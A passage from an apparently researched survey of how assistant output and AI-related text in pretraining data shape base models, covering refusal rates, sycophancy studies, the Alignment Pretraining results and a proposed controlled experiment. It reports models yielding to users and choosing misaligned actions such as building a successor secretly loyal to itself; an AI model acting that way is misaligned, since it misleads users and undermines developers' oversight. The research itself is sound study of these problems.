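This pattern fits the explanation that ChatGPT text taught the newer base models to refuse like a chatbot before any fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues consider that explanation possible but say they haven't shown it. LLaMA was also a weaker model that sometimes only repeated the request, and pretraining methods had changed since. Readers of the post added that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had put instruction data into its pretraining, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. If Qwen 1.5's developers also added instruction data, a date cutoff on web pages would not have kept it out.

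One reader informally tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, which predates InstructGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of the refusals were incompetent. The test suggests that a model can learn from human writing alone that an assistant sometimes declines. The difference between the two refusal rates also supports the earlier warning about testing a base model with a plain prompt.

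### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it changes its answers to agree with the user. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using invented users who described themselves and gave an opinion before asking for the model's. Larger models agreed with the user far more often than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and even models trained without it agreed with the user.

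nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got a different result. There were two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, agreed 53.7% of the time and the newer base model davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. The instruction-trained text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, and in an earlier run on the same kind of questions both had agreed more than 90% of the time.

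In the comments, Perez asked whether the two studies had scored the answers differently. nostalgebraist tried the original method and got similar results. Another reader noticed a difference in the prompt, but correcting it moved davinci only to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. The disagreement remained unexplained, but ChatGPT's output is an unlikely cause, because Perez and colleagues had trained their models by 2022 and davinci dates from 2020.

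Researchers still use davinci-002 as an example of a clean model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) calls it relatively "clean" and compares it to pre-nuclear steel. The paper says newer base models such as Llama or Mistral could have been trained on other models' output. But OpenAI released davinci-002 in 2023, after ChatGPT, so its release date doesn't show that its training data predates ChatGPT.

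*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is giving up an answer when the user objects. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions.

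They measured deference by how far a claim moved the model. If the model gives its own answer probability p(a) and the suggested answer p(x), its lead is

ln p(a) − ln p(x),

and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If post-training raises the probabilities to 97% and 1%, the lead is 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer, although the model is just as responsive to the claim. Counting changed answers would wrongly suggest that post-training had made the model less deferential.

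By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims, and a professor's claim moved each model more than a claim from a stranger described as usually wrong. Much of the effect came just from mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

Models gave way to objections mostly because of post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers, while the finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly. All of these models came out after ChatGPT, so their corpora may have included assistant output, but any such output was not enough to make the base models give way easily.

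Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that a model can become more likely to yield to user disagreement before post-training. They gave a model a verdict on a moral case, presented as its own, and then had the user disagree. Their score is the increase in the probability that the model reverses the verdict when the user disagrees rather than making a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until post-training, although that model's pretraining data also included instruction-style text.

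The jump in OLMo-3 is a good reason to suspect that instruction data was the cause, but the developers changed the rest of the training mixture at the same time. They had added the instruction data deliberately, which is now common practice in pretraining. A researcher who wants an assistant-free base model therefore has to check what the developer added to the training data as well as the dates of the web pages.

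### Base models trained on newer text

Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers the closest comparison of older and newer base models. It compares Pythia with OLMo 2, whose training text is newer and contains transcripts of assistants. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in Pythia's training text, the Pile, and in the open corpus Dolma v1.7, a stand-in for OLMo 2's training text. The phrase never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, but it occurs about 730 times in Dolma, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example conversations used for OLMo 2's post-training, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens.

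The count for the Pile is a useful control for phrase searches because it shows that people almost never wrote this phrase before assistants existed. Most of the 730 occurrences in Dolma are therefore probably chatbot output or quotations of it.

The newer data didn't teach OLMo 2 the standard disclaimer, although Šekrst had expected it to. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the finished 1-billion-parameter base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.13%. The first stage of post-training raised this to 24.6%.

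Newer data did seem to make a difference in stories. Pythia described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all of these accidental. OLMo 2's base versions did so 765 times, 74% of them in response to prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. OLMo 2 had apparently learned to write dialogue for a chatbot without adopting the role by default.

Pythia and OLMo 2 were both small models, and they differed in size and amount of training as well as in the age of their data. Šekrst also didn't give Pythia the same post-training as OLMo 2. The 730 occurrences could have made the disclaimer easier to bring out later without changing the base model's answers. Only a comparison after identical post-training would show whether they did.

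Other recent work also suggests that much of an assistant's character comes from post-training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers found the internal direction associated with the assistant in the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activations of each model's base version. The base models then tended to write as helpful kinds of people, and the results suggest that the association with being an AI came later, in post-training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks was small or near zero in base models and emerged through post-training.

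Some newer base models behave like assistants with little prompting, but not all do, so a model's date is an unreliable guide to how assistant-like it is. The base version of Qwen 1.5 handled a chat layout easily in the refusal tests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a later model from the same family, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

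### Training on more or less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as articles and stories. In one model's documents AI systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

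The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want, such as designing a successor that is secretly loyal to the model itself. The invented documents covered the questions drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

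| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall on the textbook questions is the most convincing result, because the training data contained no invented documents written for those questions. The effect also persisted after post-training, which used the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs for all four models. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less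 misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

The experiment varied text about AI, so it bears on the cutoff only indirectly. It shows that about 1% of a corpus can affect behaviour after post-training, and that human commentary on AI might matter even without assistant output. Tice and colleagues had models such as GPT-5 Mini write the invented documents, so those documents were assistant output. Machine authorship can't explain the gap between 51% and 9%, since both sets of documents were machine-written and similar in number, but it could have contributed to the difference between either of those models and the model trained on ordinary text.

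The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents because they discussed AI, and it probably took out some pasted chatbot answers along with the human commentary, so it doesn't isolate assistant output either.

### Whether post-training swamps earlier data

Some alignment researchers accept that text about AI affects a base model but expect post-training to swamp the effect. Suppose a model can adopt either a good or a bad character. The odds of the good one, in bits, are

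log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + b,

where b is the evidence that post-training supplies. If text about bad AI cuts the odds to a quarter, that costs 2 bits. If post-training supplies 20 bits, the odds of the good character are still about 260,000 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 without the bad text. For a model with extensive post-training, the earlier difference would hardly matter.

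The argument works only for behaviour that post-training addresses. If two characters give the same answers throughout post-training but differ in situations it never covers, then b is zero between them, and the earlier 2 bits still determine which is more likely. Training also may not work much like this sort of updating.

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training overrides the effect of earlier data. The gap between 34% and 9% shows that the earlier data still affected the models trained by Tice and colleagues after post-training. But their post-training was simpler than that of commercial assistants, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. Huang and Cai found that post-training largely determined which questions a model yielded on, even when the base model already yielded often. A finished model's own preference-training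 stage predicted most of that pattern, while its base model predicted little.

The researcher in the earlier example post-trains a model on 5,000 answers, none of which are refusals. Such a small dataset gives the model little evidence about when to refuse, so the model's earlier training is likely to matter more than it would in a commercial assistant trained on many refusals. Even if an experiment showed that post-training outweighs earlier data in commercial assistants, the same might not be true of the researcher's model.

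### The cost of old text

Models trained on old text handle recent material less well. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text collected up to different years. The models did worse on test data from a different period than their training text, and fine-tuning didn't make up the loss. Hugging Face also trained models on single snapshots, and those trained on the newest snapshots did well, though factors other than age may explain that.

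A model whose training text stops at 2022 has no information about later software or events. That is a serious handicap in a product, but it matters less in a test of whether the model refuses to explain how to pick a lock. Models limited to text from a century ago are missing far more, including much of the vocabulary of modern requests.

### An experiment that could isolate assistant output

Comparing LLaMA with Gemma, or Pythia with OLMo 2, can't show how assistant output in the training data affects a model, because too much else differs between them. Hugging Face's snapshot models are all the same size, but the training data for the old and new ones still differs in subject matter and in how much human commentary on ChatGPT it contains. To isolate the effect, a researcher needs to use the same corpus and change only the amount of assistant output in it.

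Let C_d be the clean corpus C₀ with a share d of its tokens replaced by assistant output. After identical post-training T, the effect on the before-and-after comparison is

D = [R(C_d, T) − R(C_d, 0)] − [R(C₀, T) − R(C₀, 0)].

If D is close to zero even at a high dose, the researcher can trust results from a contaminated corpus, at least for refusals under that post-training. People should write the post-training answers, because chatbot answers would put assistant output into both models.

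Two more versions of the corpus would help explain any effect. One would replace the assistant's answers with human answers to the same questions, to test whether the question-and-answer format alone can produce the effect. The other would replace the assistant's answers with articles people wrote about chatbots, to test the effect of commentary. Each version should have the same number of tokens, and the researcher should train several models on each to see how much the results vary by chance.

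The test also needs more than the 100 requests that Kissane and colleagues used. When refusal rates are near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 requests per model. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 1,570 requests per model.

None of the studies described above ran this experiment. Tice and colleagues used a similar design, but they varied the text's portrayal of AI. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so training three models on each of the four versions of the corpus would take about 240,000 hours. Twelve models the size of Hugging Face's snapshot models would take about 3,750 hours.

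Small models are less capable, and they also train on fewer documents. With 27 billion tokens per model, one part in ten thousand is only about 5,400 documents of 500 tokens each, far fewer than the 159,000 pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot. The small experiment could therefore miss an effect that depends on the number of documents.

A version that needs less compute would start with an existing model trained on old text, such as Pythia, and train it a little further. Tice and colleagues used this approach with 1 billion extra tokens, half from invented documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. This lowered misalignment even after post-training. A researcher could replace the invented documents with assistant answers for one copy of Pythia and with human answers to the same questions for another, then give both copies the same post-training. Tice and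 colleagues found that text added late affected the base model more than text spread throughout training, so this test would probably exaggerate the effect of chatbot pages scattered through a corpus. Finding no difference between the two copies would therefore be fairly reassuring.
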